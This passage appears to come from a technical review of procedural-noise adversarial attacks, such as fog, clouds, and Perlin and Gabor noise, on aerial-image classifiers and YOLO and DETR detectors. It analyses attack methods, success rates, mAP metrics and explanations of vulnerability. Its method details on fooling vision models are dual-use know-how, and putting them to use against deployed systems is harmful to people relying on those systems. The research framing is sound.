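F = 0.8·C + 0.2

x′ = 0.6·F + 0.4·x

The attack then takes 20 steps of 1/255 along the sign of the gradient, with momentum as in MIM, and blurs the mask slightly after each step.

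FogFool changes each value of the mask separately, whereas the FBM attack in ImageNet-UA adjusts the Perlin grid vectors. FogFool therefore has as many unknowns as a pixel attack, and the noise generator only provides the starting point. In effect, it is a blurred pixel attack on a photograph that is already foggy. Its budget is moderate. Twenty steps can change a mask value by at most 20/255, and the two blending formulas multiply that by 0.48, so the gradient steps can change a pixel by no more than about 10 grey levels on top of the fog.

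Those small changes cause nearly all the errors, since the unoptimised fog had little effect on most of the eight networks. After optimisation, FogFool fooled the networks it was computed on for 96.8% of correctly classified images in UCM, a set of aerial photographs in 21 land-use classes, and for 99.96% in the larger NWPU set. When it aimed for a chosen wrong label, it succeeded on 97.7% in UCM and 99.9% in NWPU. Plain PGD was slightly better at causing any error, with 99.8% on UCM and 99.97% on NWPU, so the fog offers no advantage in success rate on known networks.

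Zhuang and colleagues see transfer as the fog's main advantage. They computed it on three networks together and tested it on five others. TI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient to improve transfer, was the best of the seven pixel attacks on average.

| Unseen network | UCM, FogFool | UCM, TI-FGSM | NWPU, FogFool | NWPU, TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.2% | 19.4% | 74.6% | 48.4% |
| VGG-16 | 41.8% | 40.6% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
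| ResNet-101 | 56.8% | 61.8% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet-201 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.6% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Average | 51.6% | 50.6% | 83.7% | 76.3% |

Much of FogFool's lead comes from AlexNet, the oldest network. Without AlexNet, FogFool would average 53.4% on UCM, below TI-FGSM's 58.4%, and its lead on NWPU would shrink from about 7 points to 3. The attacks also have no common limit on how visible their changes can be, because the fog has no ε and the study does not give the ε of the pixel attacks. A fairer test would add the same unoptimised fog to the photographs before running TI-FGSM, to show whether the fog itself helps the attack transfer.

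To explain the transfer, Zhuang and colleagues measured how similarly an attack shifts the internal features of different networks, on a scale where 1 means the same shift. FogFool averaged 0.449 on NWPU, compared with 0.382 for the best pixel attack. On UCM the two were nearly equal, at 0.3944 and 0.3942, which is consistent with FogFool's small lead on that dataset.

An attacker without gradients can optimise Perlin clouds, but has to reduce the number of unknowns. The method in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* mixes grids of five sizes, with 11,418 vector components in total. Adjusting each one by trial and error would be too hard, so a generator network produces them all from 52 numbers. An evolutionary search adjusts those numbers, five mixing weights and the thickness of the cloud. The attack fooled networks on 90.7% of UCM images and 94.7%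 of NWPU images, averaging 207 and 149 queries per success. FogFool's rates are about 5 or 6 percentage points higher, but it needs the classifier's weights, and the two studies tested partly different networks.

### Realistic, or only recognisable?

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could still recognise the objects in attacked images. Four people labelled each image by choosing from a list, and the majority answer was correct for 93.4% of images with optimised Gabor noise, compared with 95.4% of unaltered images. The noise therefore had little effect on recognition, but the test did not measure whether people noticed it or thought it looked natural. The test also did not include the fog and FBM attacks.

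The claim that generated fog and clouds look realistic has not yet been tested. Zhuang and colleagues call their fog visually natural on the basis of example images, without an image-quality score or a test with viewers. The cloud study adjusts the colour channels to imitate real clouds and argues that people are less likely to notice its clouds than other attacks, but it also relies on examples. Yan and colleagues say in their discussion that procedural noise can produce "shadings" inspired by human perception, but they do not measure this. A direct test would mix real foggy photographs with generated ones and ask people who work with aerial images to tell them apart.

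Even if the fog passed such a test, an attacker would have to add it to the image file rather than to the physical scene. FogFool's success depends on changes of a few grey levels at the scale of a few pixels, and nobody can shape real fog that precisely.

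## Testing object detectors

Procedural noise also degrades object detectors, but only two published studies appear to have tested this. Co and colleagues tested YOLO v3 for the final version of their 2018 paper, and a study from December 2025 tested YOLOv5. Both are YOLO ("you only look once") detectors, which find every object in a single pass through a network. Three quarters of the random Perlin patterns cut YOLO v3's mean average precision (mAP) by half or more. Gradient attacks have done more damage under tighter limits on pixel changes, though nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of attack on the same detector under equal conditions.

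### Overlap, precision, recall and mAP

A detector's box rarely matches the labelled box exactly, so a scoring program first has to decide which boxes count as correct. It uses the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share / area that they cover together

If the detector places a 100-pixel-wide box 20 pixels too far to the right, the predicted and true boxes share 80 pixels of width and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. The predicted box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

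A true positive is a box with the right class and an IoU above the threshold. A false positive is a box that matches no object, or a second box on an object the detector has already found. A false negative is an object without a correct box. A misplaced or mislabelled box therefore often counts twice, once as a false positive and once as a missed object. Two ratios follow from these counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

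recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In an invented scene with ten people, noise could make a detector fail in two opposite ways.

| | Correct boxes | False boxes | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the noise | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Noise that hides people | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Noise that invents people | 9 | 21 | 30% | 90% | 0.27 to 0.90 |

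Average precision combines precision and recall for one class. The program ranks the boxes by confidence and accepts them one at a time, so recall rises. For each level of recall, it takes the best precision the detector achieves at that level or a higher one, then averages these values over all levels from 0 to 100%. Levels that the detector never reaches count as zero. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

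The last row has a range because the result depends on the confidence of the false boxes. If they all rank above the correct boxes, average precision falls to 0.27. If they all rank below, it stays at 0.90, even though the detector reports twenty more people who are not there. A tester should therefore also report precision and recall at the confidence threshold the system uses in practice.

Papers also compute mAP at different IoU thresholds. Some use 0.5 alone, while others average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives much lower scores. On the same unaltered photographs, YOLOv5 scored 0.486 by the first method and 0.289 by the second.

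### YOLO v3 and 3,000 patterns

Co and colleagues tested YOLO v3 on 1,000 random validation images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects in 80 classes. The input size was 416 × 416 pixels. They added 1,000 Perlin, 1,000 Gabor and 1,000 random-sign patterns to each image at ε = 16 and scored the results at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They drew the noise parameters at random, as in the classifier experiment.

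Perlin noise was again stronger than Gabor noise on average, and 75% of its patterns at least halved the mAP. The most damaging single pattern was a Gabor pattern, which lowered the mAP to 0.09. With random signs, the mAP was about 0.34 and hardly varied between patterns.

The text of the paper does not give the mAP on unaltered images, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the patterns' structure. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured an mAP of 0.549 for YOLOv3 on COCO in *TOG*, a study of gradient attacks. If the starting mAP was similar here, half of it is about 0.27, only 0.07 below the score with random signs. Some of the patterns that "halved" the mAP would then have done little more damage than unstructured noise. The most damaging Gabor pattern, however, would have removed about 84% of the mAP, compared with 38% for random signs.

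That 38% is surprisingly high. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that random noise with a limit of 10 removed only 2.8% of YOLOv3's mAP. That noise was weaker, perhaps much weaker. If its values were spread evenly between −10 and 10, its mean squared change was about an eighth of that of random signs at 16. The two groups also used different copies of YOLOv3, and each copy needs its own random-noise baseline.

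Perlin patterns with a high sine frequency reduced the detector's performance the most, as they did for most of the classifiers. The sine frequency had a correlation stronger than −0.72 with precision, recall and mAP. For Gabor noise, the stripe period correlated moderately with precision (0.4) but not with recall or mAP, so broader stripes tended to produce fewer false boxes but did not reduce the number of objects the detector missed. Co and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use Bayesian optimisation to minimise a chosen metric, such as recall, but they did not try this on the detector.

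### People, zebras and toasters

For most patterns, recall and mAP fell while precision held steady or fell too. The results for single classes are more informative because mAP weights every class equally, so "person", the most common class in COCO, makes up only 1/80 of the mAP.

Perlin noise mainly caused the detector to miss people, as in the second row of the invented scene. Recall and mAP for "person" dropped sharply, while precision rose by less than 0.10, so the people it still detected were slightly more likely to be real. Co and colleagues suggest this would matter most in surveillance and self-driving vehicles.

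For the "zebra" class, precision, recall and mAP all fell, so the detector missed real zebras and reported false ones. It may have mistaken stripes in the noise for zebras, though the experiment did not test this.

All three metrics improved for "toaster", "book" and "backpack". Co and colleagues think this may be because the test images contained few examples of these classes. In a class with only three objects, finding one more raises recall by 33 percentage points, so chance alone could produce such a gain. This explanation is more plausible for toasters than for books, which are common in COCO. A tester who reports results by class should give the number of objects in each, and should not attribute an improvement in a rare class to the noise.

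### YOLOv5 and a single Perlin setting

*Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* tested a pretrained YOLOv5 on 999 vehicle-related COCO images. The researchers used one Perlin noise configuration, with a period of 30 pixels, a sine frequency of 30 and two octaves. They took the sign of the pattern and changed pixel values by up to 30. They then tried to remove the noise with an autoencoder, a network that encodes and reconstructs an image.

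| Images | mAP, thresholds 0.5 to 0.95 | mAP at 0.5 | mAP at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, after the autoencoder | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The noise reduced the mAP by 0.125, or 43%. The autoencoder restored 0.006 of that, or about 5%. It recovered 14% of the loss at the 0.5 threshold but made the score at 0.75 slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to lost detail, which makes it harder to place boxes precisely.

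The weak recovery is unsurprising given the autoencoder's design. It was trained only to reproduce clean images, so it never learned to recognise noise. Its hidden layer also holds about 2.7 times as many numbers as the image (32 values at each of 200 × 200 positions, compared with three at each of 400 × 400), so it had room to keep the pattern. The researchers did not run clean images through the autoencoder, which would have shown how much reconstruction alone reduces accuracy.

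The attack half of the experiment has larger gaps. Its budget of 30 is almost twice the 16 used on YOLO v3, and the mean squared change is about 3.5 times as large. It also lacks a badly needed random-noise baseline. With a period of 30 and a sine frequency of 30, the formula given earlier fits a light and a dark band into a single pixel near each grid point. Much of the pattern was therefore probably speckle, and plain random signs of the same strength might have done similar damage. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one noise setting and did not test gradient attacks or an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

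YOLOv5 lost a smaller share of its mAP under this noise than YOLO v3 did under most Perlin patterns at half the budget. The images, classes and noise settings were all different, so this comparison doesn't show that YOLOv5 is more robust.

### How gradient attacks target a detector

A gradient attack on a classifier only has to raise one loss, but a detector's loss has several parts. For YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of terms for whether each candidate box contains an object (its "objectness"), where the box is and which class it belongs to. Their attack, TOG, takes the same steps as PGD, except that each one lowers a loss L\* instead of raising the ordinary loss. The attacker chooses L\* according to the desired error:

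- To hide objects, L\* is the ordinary loss for an image labelled as empty. Lowering it teaches the image, so to speak, to look empty to the detector.
- To invent objects, L\* is the negative of the loss for the detector's original output, so each step moves the detections away from that output.
- To mislabel objects, L\* is the loss for the original boxes with wrong class labels.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes a narrower attack that uses only the objectness terms to hide real objects or create false ones, since these terms largely determine whether the detector keeps a box.

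With a limit of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale) and ten steps, the hiding attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 0.549 to 0.005. The inventing attack lowered it to 0.059, and the mislabelling attack lowered it to between 0.009 and 0.070, depending on how the wrong labels were chosen. Chow and colleagues note that hiding objects mainly reduces recall, while inventing them mainly reduces precision.

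They also computed universal patterns that hide objects in any image. The method builds each pattern much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for classifiers. It makes up to 50 passes through 12,800 training images and keeps the same limit of 0.031. Computing the pattern for one detector took eight hours, but adding it to a new image takes about a thousandth of a second. On COCO, the method left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 0.127. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, a pattern for the detector SSD512 was less effective and lowered the mAP from 0.798 to 0.462.

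Chow and colleagues call this universal attack black-box because applying the pattern requires no gradients. But they computed each pattern on the same detector they tested, so their results are for a white-box attack, as the term is used for classifiers.

### What the numbers can and cannot rank

The table compares the main results. The scores for the gradient attacks appear to use an IoU threshold of 0.5, as the other scores do. The starting value of 0.55 in the first two rows is an assumption based on the result of Chow and colleagues.

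| Perturbation | Detector | Limit, 0–255 scale | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, three quarters of 1,000 patterns | YOLO v3 | 16 | about 0.55 | about 0.27 or less |
| Gabor, worst of 1,000 patterns | YOLO v3 | 16 | about 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Perlin, one setting | YOLOv5 | 30 | 0.486 | 0.278 |
| TOG, one universal pattern | YOLOv3 | 8 | 0.549 | 0.127 |
| TOG, hiding objects in each image | YOLOv3 | 8 | 0.549 | 0.005 |
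| TOG, any error in each image, rewritten code | YOLOv3 | 10 | 0.528 | 0.217 |

A gradient attack computed for each image is clearly stronger than a random noise pattern, since it nearly eliminated correct detections with half the perturbation budget. The ranking of universal patterns is less certain. The most damaging Gabor pattern left a lower mAP than the universal TOG pattern, but it had twice the budget and was selected from 1,000 patterns using the same images on which it was scored. A typical Perlin pattern probably did less damage than the TOG pattern, despite having a larger budget.

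Results for the same gradient attack also vary widely. The last row comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who rewrote TOG for a different software framework and warn that their results may differ from the originals. Their version of the hiding attack left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 0.321, compared with 0.005 in the original study, even though they allowed slightly larger changes and used the same number of steps (ten). As with classifiers, a fair comparison of procedural noise with a gradient attack therefore requires running both on the same copy of the detector.

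Fooling rates cannot replace mAP here. Nguyen and colleagues left them out because each paper defines a successful attack differently, and some count an image as fooled only if every bounding box disappears.

### A universal pattern behind the objects

In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of universal patterns on detectors. They computed one pattern on each of 19 detectors and tried each pattern on all of them. They left the labelled objects untouched and replaced everything around them with the pattern. The pattern computed on YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 model in the test, lowered that model's mAP from 0.689 to 0.261.

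These results don't show how faint noise affects detectors, because the attack can change the background without limit. They do show why a random baseline matters. Replacing the background with random noise lowered YOLOv5x's mAP to 0.593, and the patterns computed on the other 18 detectors lowered it to between 0.479 and 0.565. Lian and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers well, but on this detector the transferred patterns lowered mAP by only 0.03 to 0.11 more than random noise did. The pattern computed on YOLOv5x itself lowered it by 0.33 more than random noise.

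### Transformers and recent YOLO versions

There appears to be no published test of faint procedural noise on a transformer-based detector or on any YOLO version after YOLOv5. Tests with gradient attacks and ordinary image damage give some idea of how these detectors would respond.

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR, which uses a transformer to output a set of boxes directly. They used FGSM, PGD and C&W, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. DETR was about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors. The perturbations transferred well among the four versions but only to a limited extent to Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), by contrast, images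 altered to fool YOLOv8x also misled Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a detector based on the Swin Transformer. How well perturbations transfer between detectors evidently depends on the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer more widely with an attack called EBAD, which they computed on four older detectors at a limit of 10. The table gives the share of mAP that some of the unseen detectors lost.

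| Detector | Random noise | EBAD |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 23.3% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 6.1% |

DETR lost as much as Faster R-CNN, so using a transformer does not protect a detector by itself. The three newer models lost far less. GLIP and Grounding DINO learned from images paired with text, and RTMDet is a recent convolutional design, so better training may matter more than the type of network. EBAD is also a mild test of mAP because it is designed to change labels. DETR lost only 8.0% even when Nguyen and colleagues computed the attack on DETR. The apparent conflict with the result of Nazeri and colleagues is probably due to EBAD being the weaker attack.

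Performance fell most on small objects. RTMDet-L lost 23.3% of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, but 8.3% on those larger than 96 × 96. *Robust Onion* (2026) reports a similar weakness without an adversary. On a coarser version of an image, GLIP stopped detecting small objects and put several objects into one box. A test with procedural noise should therefore report results by object size, since a good overall score could hide a failure to detect distant pedestrians.

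*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested newer YOLO versions on images with adversarial patches, which are small squares made to fool classifiers, both alone and combined with natural noise. The patches alone lowered YOLOv8's mAP from 0.367 to 0.334, and patches with noise lowered it to 0.159. YOLOv11's mAP fell from 0.457 to 0.415 with patches alone and to 0.255 with patches and noise. The comparison includes no images with noise alone, so it is unclear whether the patches contributed much to the larger drop. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures how much mAP YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR lose as image damage becomes more severe. Procedural noise could be added to such a test as another kind of damage, with ε as the severity.

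Some attacks on current detectors are meant to cause harm that mAP does not measure. *TrackFlood* (2026) trains a separate universal pattern for each of YOLOv10-n, YOLO26-n and RT-DETR-l that makes the detector report as many objects as possible. The false detections overload and slow the tracker, the program that follows objects from one video frame to the next. The researchers measure detections per frame and the tracker's running time on held-out driving videos. Procedural noise that causes false detections could have the same effect, and a tester would find it only by counting detections.

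## Why networks respond to these patterns

It is unclear why a faint Perlin or Gabor pattern disturbs networks so much more than random speckle of the same strength. Researchers have proposed that the patterns may activate simple feature detectors in a network's early layers, contain frequencies to which the network is sensitive, interfere with its tendency to recognise objects by texture, or act like confusing shading. These explanations overlap, since an edge detector responds more to some frequencies than to others, and many textures consist largely of repeated edges.

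Much of the evidence is only visual resemblance between noise patterns and images computed from a network. Correlations are somewhat stronger evidence, and the best evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change the network or the pattern and measure the effect on errors.

### Low-level features and the singular vector attack

In their 2018 paper, Co and colleagues argue that procedural noise exploits the low-level features, such as edges and stripes, that a network detects in its early layers. They see Gabor noise as a simple collection of such features and Perlin noise as a more complex mixture, which may be why Perlin noise is stronger. Their main evidence is that Gabor kernels resemble the filters that networks learn in their first layers, and that some noise patterns resemble the output of the singular vector attack, which targets one layer at a time.

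Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced this attack. Let h(x) be the activations (outputs) of one hidden layer for the image x. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that changes them the most:

maximise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖_q subject to ‖δ‖∞ = ε

The number q sets how much weight the largest changes get. Because δ is small, the change in the activations is roughly linear:

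h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x)δ

The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. To find one pattern for many images, the attack stacks their Jacobians into a matrix J and maximises ‖Jδ‖_q. The solution for ε = 1 is called a singular vector, and the maximum it reaches is the singular value. The tester then multiplies the vector by the desired ε.

For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, storing J would take about 30 terabytes. The attack therefore uses the power method, which needs only the products of J and its transpose Jᵀ with a vector. Standard deep-learning software can compute these without writing out J. Starting from a random v, the program repeats

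v ← sign(Jᵀψ(Jv)), where ψ(u) = sign(u)·|u|^(q−1)

Here Jv is the change in the layer, ψ emphasises its largest entries, and Jᵀ converts the result into a direction for each pixel value. Taking the sign then moves every value to the limit. Replacing the layer with the loss and the batch with a single image gives FGSM.

Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images, q = 10 and ε = 10, and counted changed predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table lists the layers from input to output.

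| Network | Layer | Singular value | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19 | Third block, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19 | Third block, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | Third block, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | First convolution | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | Fifth stage, normalisation layer | 139 | 34% |

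Khrulkov and Oseledets conclude that layers near the input seem to give stronger patterns. The earliest layer listed gave the best pattern in both networks, but the VGG-19 rates do not fall steadily with depth. A larger singular value also does not mean more errors, so disturbing a layer strongly is not enough to change the label. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed 60% of VGG-16's predictions and 47% of ResNet-50's, more than the best patterns computed on those networks (52% and 44%). Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that edge-like noise transfers because different networks learn to detect edges.

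The attack is designed to disturb the activations of a chosen layer, but its link to procedural noise is only visual. Co and colleagues (2019) note that its patterns for early layers resemble Gabor noise. In their study, the median random Gabor pattern also changed about as many of VGG-19's and ResNet-50's predictions as the attack does, at a slightly larger budget. However, two patterns can be equally harmful for different reasons. A more direct test would compute ‖Js‖_q for a noise pattern s and divide it by the largest value possible at the same ε. A ratio near 1 would mean that the noise disturbs the layer almost as much as any pattern could.

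In transfer learning, developers often reuse the early layers of an ImageNet network, unchanged, in a model for another task. If those layers cause the weakness, as the low-level explanation suggests, the new model should inherit it. Co and colleagues left measuring this to future work.

### Sensitivity to waves of certain frequencies

The singular vector attack computes its pattern from a network's trained weights. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) argue in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that the convolutional structure alone determines much of how such a pattern looks.

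A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose the image is N pixels wide and high and wraps around at its edges, and the input is a wave

w(a, b) = exp(2πi(ua + vb)/N)

where a and b are pixel coordinates and u and v count the cycles across the image in each direction. Applying a filter k gives

(k ∗ w)(a, b) = K(u, v) · w(a, b), with K(u, v) = Σ k(c, d) · exp(−2πi(uc + vd)/N)

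The output is the same wave multiplied by a constant, K(u, v), so the filter can strengthen, weaken or shift the wave but cannot turn it into another pattern. The same is true of any number of such layers. If the network has no other operations, the input it amplifies most for its size (in the ℓ2 norm) is therefore a single wave, with some mixture of colours. These waves are called Fourier basis functions.

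Even a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour responds most to a middle range of frequencies. It multiplies the height of a horizontal wave with a period of T pixels by 2·|sin(2π/T)|. This factor is 2 for a period of 4 pixels, 1.4 for 8 and 0.4 for 32. It is 0 for a period of 2, because both neighbours then always have the same value.

Tsuzuku and Sato show that batch normalisation and skip connections don't change the conclusion. With layers that skip or average pixels, the pattern the network is most sensitive to becomes a combination of a few waves instead of a single wave. Their proof does not cover the nonlinear operations in real networks, so they tested the idea experimentally.

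The single Fourier attack adds the same wave to every image. The tester only has to choose the wave's two frequencies, u and v, by trying different pairs on a small batch of images and keeping the pair that changes the most predicted labels. Bayesian optimisation should also work, because small filters respond almost identically to neighbouring frequencies, which therefore have similar effects. In the signed version, every pixel value changes by ε, the maximum allowed, which turns the wave into hard-edged stripes.

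The next table gives the share of predictions on ImageNet that changed. Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave for all four networks, choosing the one with the highest average effect on them.

| Perturbation | Limit, 0–255 scale | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave | 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
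| Single wave, signed | 10 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best existing universal perturbation | 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise | 20 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Single wave, signed | 20 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

If the random noise was drawn uniformly from the allowed range, it is a weak baseline, because on average it changes pixels by half the maximum. Random noise at 20 would then change pixels as much on average as the signed wave at 10, but it still changed less than half as many predictions.

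Results varied more on small images. With a separate wave for each network, the attack changed 50.7% to 82.3% of predictions on CIFAR-10, but under 1% on the handwritten digits of MNIST for three of the four networks. On house numbers, the wave and random noise each changed 0.0% of one VGG network's predictions. That network may have been robust, or it may have failed to train and given every image the same label.

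Tsuzuku and Sato also ran the attack on networks without convolution, in which every unit connects to every input. In most cases these had no especially sensitive frequencies. Because this test changed the architecture itself, it supports the idea that convolution matters, but it covers only small images and two very different kinds of network. Convolution can't be the whole cause, because in tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, random Gabor noise did far less damage to ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, than to ResNet-50.

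The rest of the evidence is correlational. ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies, and six existing universal perturbations were strong at similar frequencies. On small images, FGSM perturbations were also concentrated at the sensitive frequencies.

Tsuzuku and Sato did not test procedural noise, but Gabor noise is closely related to their waves. Gabor noise with a single orientation and period becomes a plain wave if its kernels are wide enough. With a period and standard deviation of 8 pixels, most of its energy lies between about 23 and 33 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The energy of Perlin noise is more spread out because the sine map gives it bands of many widths and directions. In the linear theory, no mixture of waves can disturb a network more than the most damaging single wave with the same mean squared change. If Perlin noise did more damage than that wave,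 the theory would be missing something important.

The parameter correlations reported for classifiers cannot replace such a test, because a parameter setting may not match the frequencies in the finished pattern. Co and colleagues, for instance, fixed the size of the Gabor kernel, so a kernel could cut off a long wave before it completed one period. A tester would need to measure the frequencies in the pattern itself.

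### Texture bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A network that relies so heavily on texture might well be vulnerable to noise that adds a new texture.

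Co and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, partly because only a few patterns pushed images toward classes with a similar texture. However, the variety of wrong labels is evidence only against the idea that the network mistakes the noise for another object's texture. The noise could also disrupt the object's own texture, so that the label depends on whatever evidence remains.

Their other argument is that YOLO v3 was vulnerable too, even though a detector must also locate objects. This is weak evidence, because locating objects does not require a shape-based network. Geirhos and colleagues built the detector Faster R-CNN on an ordinary, texture-biased ResNet-50 and on one trained to rely on shape. The two versions had almost the same mAP on PASCAL VOC, 0.707 and 0.706.

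Geirhos and colleagues created the shape-based network by training it on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. This raised the share of shape choices from 22% to 81%. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, attacked four versions of ResNet-50 with universal perturbations computed from gradients, at ε = 10. Their published rates include images that the networks misclassify even without the perturbation. The table removes these errors, assuming that the same images stay misclassified when the perturbation is added.

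| Training images | Ordinary error | Fooled by the network's own pattern | Fooled by VGG-19's pattern | Fooled by DenseNet-121's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9% | 90% | 34% | 55% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 23.3% | 85% | 31% | 49% |
| Both | 25.4% | 89% | 18% | 34% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 39.8% | 87% | 8% | 17% |

Co and colleagues conclude that shape-based training shifts networks' vulnerability to universal attacks onto other features without reducing it. That is fair for attacks fitted to each network, but the last two columns are more relevant to procedural noise, because neither those attacks nor the noise is fitted to the network under test. Training on both sets of images roughly halved the success of VGG-19's pattern with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and training on stylised images alone reduced it further. The lowest rates may be slightly misleading, because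 a network with 39.8% error gets mainly the easier images right.

The experiment is the best available intervention on texture bias, but it changed more than the bias. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies, so the network may have learned to ignore certain frequencies rather than textures. The experiment also did not include Perlin or Gabor noise.

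Later studies confirm that texture affects classification but don't settle its role in procedural noise attacks. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, found that a classifier labelled more than 25,000 pictures of plain textures as objects with over 96% confidence. They also found that more than 90% of natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that models get wrong with high confidence, contained textures other than the main one for the correct class. But they identified each image's texture from the model's own output. If the model wrongly labels a photograph "honeycomb", their method will tend to assign it a texture associated with honeycombs, so the 90% figure partly follows from how they measured it.

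The effect of shape-based training also seems to depend on the attack. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that training a network to use both shape and texture made it more robust to FGSM, a much weaker test than a pattern fitted to the network over thousands of images. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on images without texture, but worse on scrambled images, where texture is the main clue left. This is a correlation between robustness and reliance on shape, and Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, doubts that increasing shape bias is the solution.

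### The shading explanation

Yan and colleagues propose that procedural noise fools networks through shading, much as shading can disturb human vision. They also expected more visually pleasing noise to make a stronger attack, which was one reason they tried simplex noise. They did not test either idea separately from the overall error rates, and they do not define shading precisely enough to determine which patterns have more of it.

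Yan and colleagues report that their noises were more effective than earlier procedural attacks, but this is weak evidence for either idea because the noises differ in more than appearance. The comparison with human vision is also doubtful, because people still recognised nearly all the objects under Kaufmann and colleagues' optimised Gabor noise. A proper test would show people and networks the same patterns at several strengths and check whether the patterns that confuse people most also cause the most network errors.

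### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In the 2019 Gabor study, Co and colleagues suggested measuring how hidden layers respond to different families of procedural noise. No published study appears to have done this and used the results to compare the explanations.

*Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) introduces HyperNeuron, a detector that flags images that produce unusually strong activations. It averages the activations in each channel of one layer of ResNet-50 and compares the results with those for 50,000 clean images. Among the universal perturbations tested, including Perlin noise, those that caused more errors were generally also easier to detect.

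This correlation fits the low-level explanation, but also the others, because any pattern that changes the output must first change the hidden layers. The researchers monitored the eighth of the network's 16 blocks because it was the best place to detect a different attack, so the choice doesn't show where Perlin noise has the most effect. They tested only one family of procedural noise.

A study to separate the explanations would test the same networks on Perlin, simplex, Gabor and Worley noise, with equal mean squared change, and record every layer's response. It would also need interventions, because every explanation predicts some change in the activations.

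| Intervention | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the waves that make up a pattern at random, keeping their strengths | About as many errors | Sensitivity to frequencies, whatever shapes they form |
| The same | Far fewer errors | A role for visible structure, such as edges, curves or texture |
| Restore the clean activations in the few early channels that respond most | Most predictions recover | Low-level features |
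| Test the noise on the four versions of ResNet-50 | Fewer errors with shape-based training | Texture bias, if frequency content is also controlled |

The third intervention needs a control that restores the same number of randomly chosen channels, because restoring enough of any layer will repair the output. The last one would be the easiest to run, since Geirhos and colleagues have published their data and code, and sample code for Perlin and Gabor noise is also public.

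## Making a model less sensitive, and checking that it worked

Developers can make a model less sensitive to procedural noise by filtering each image before the model processes it, or by training the model on altered images. Filtering takes less computation but has done little for ImageNet classifiers. Training has done more, though the ImageNet model that resisted the noise best was about 14 percentage points less accurate on images without the noise.

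### Filtering the image

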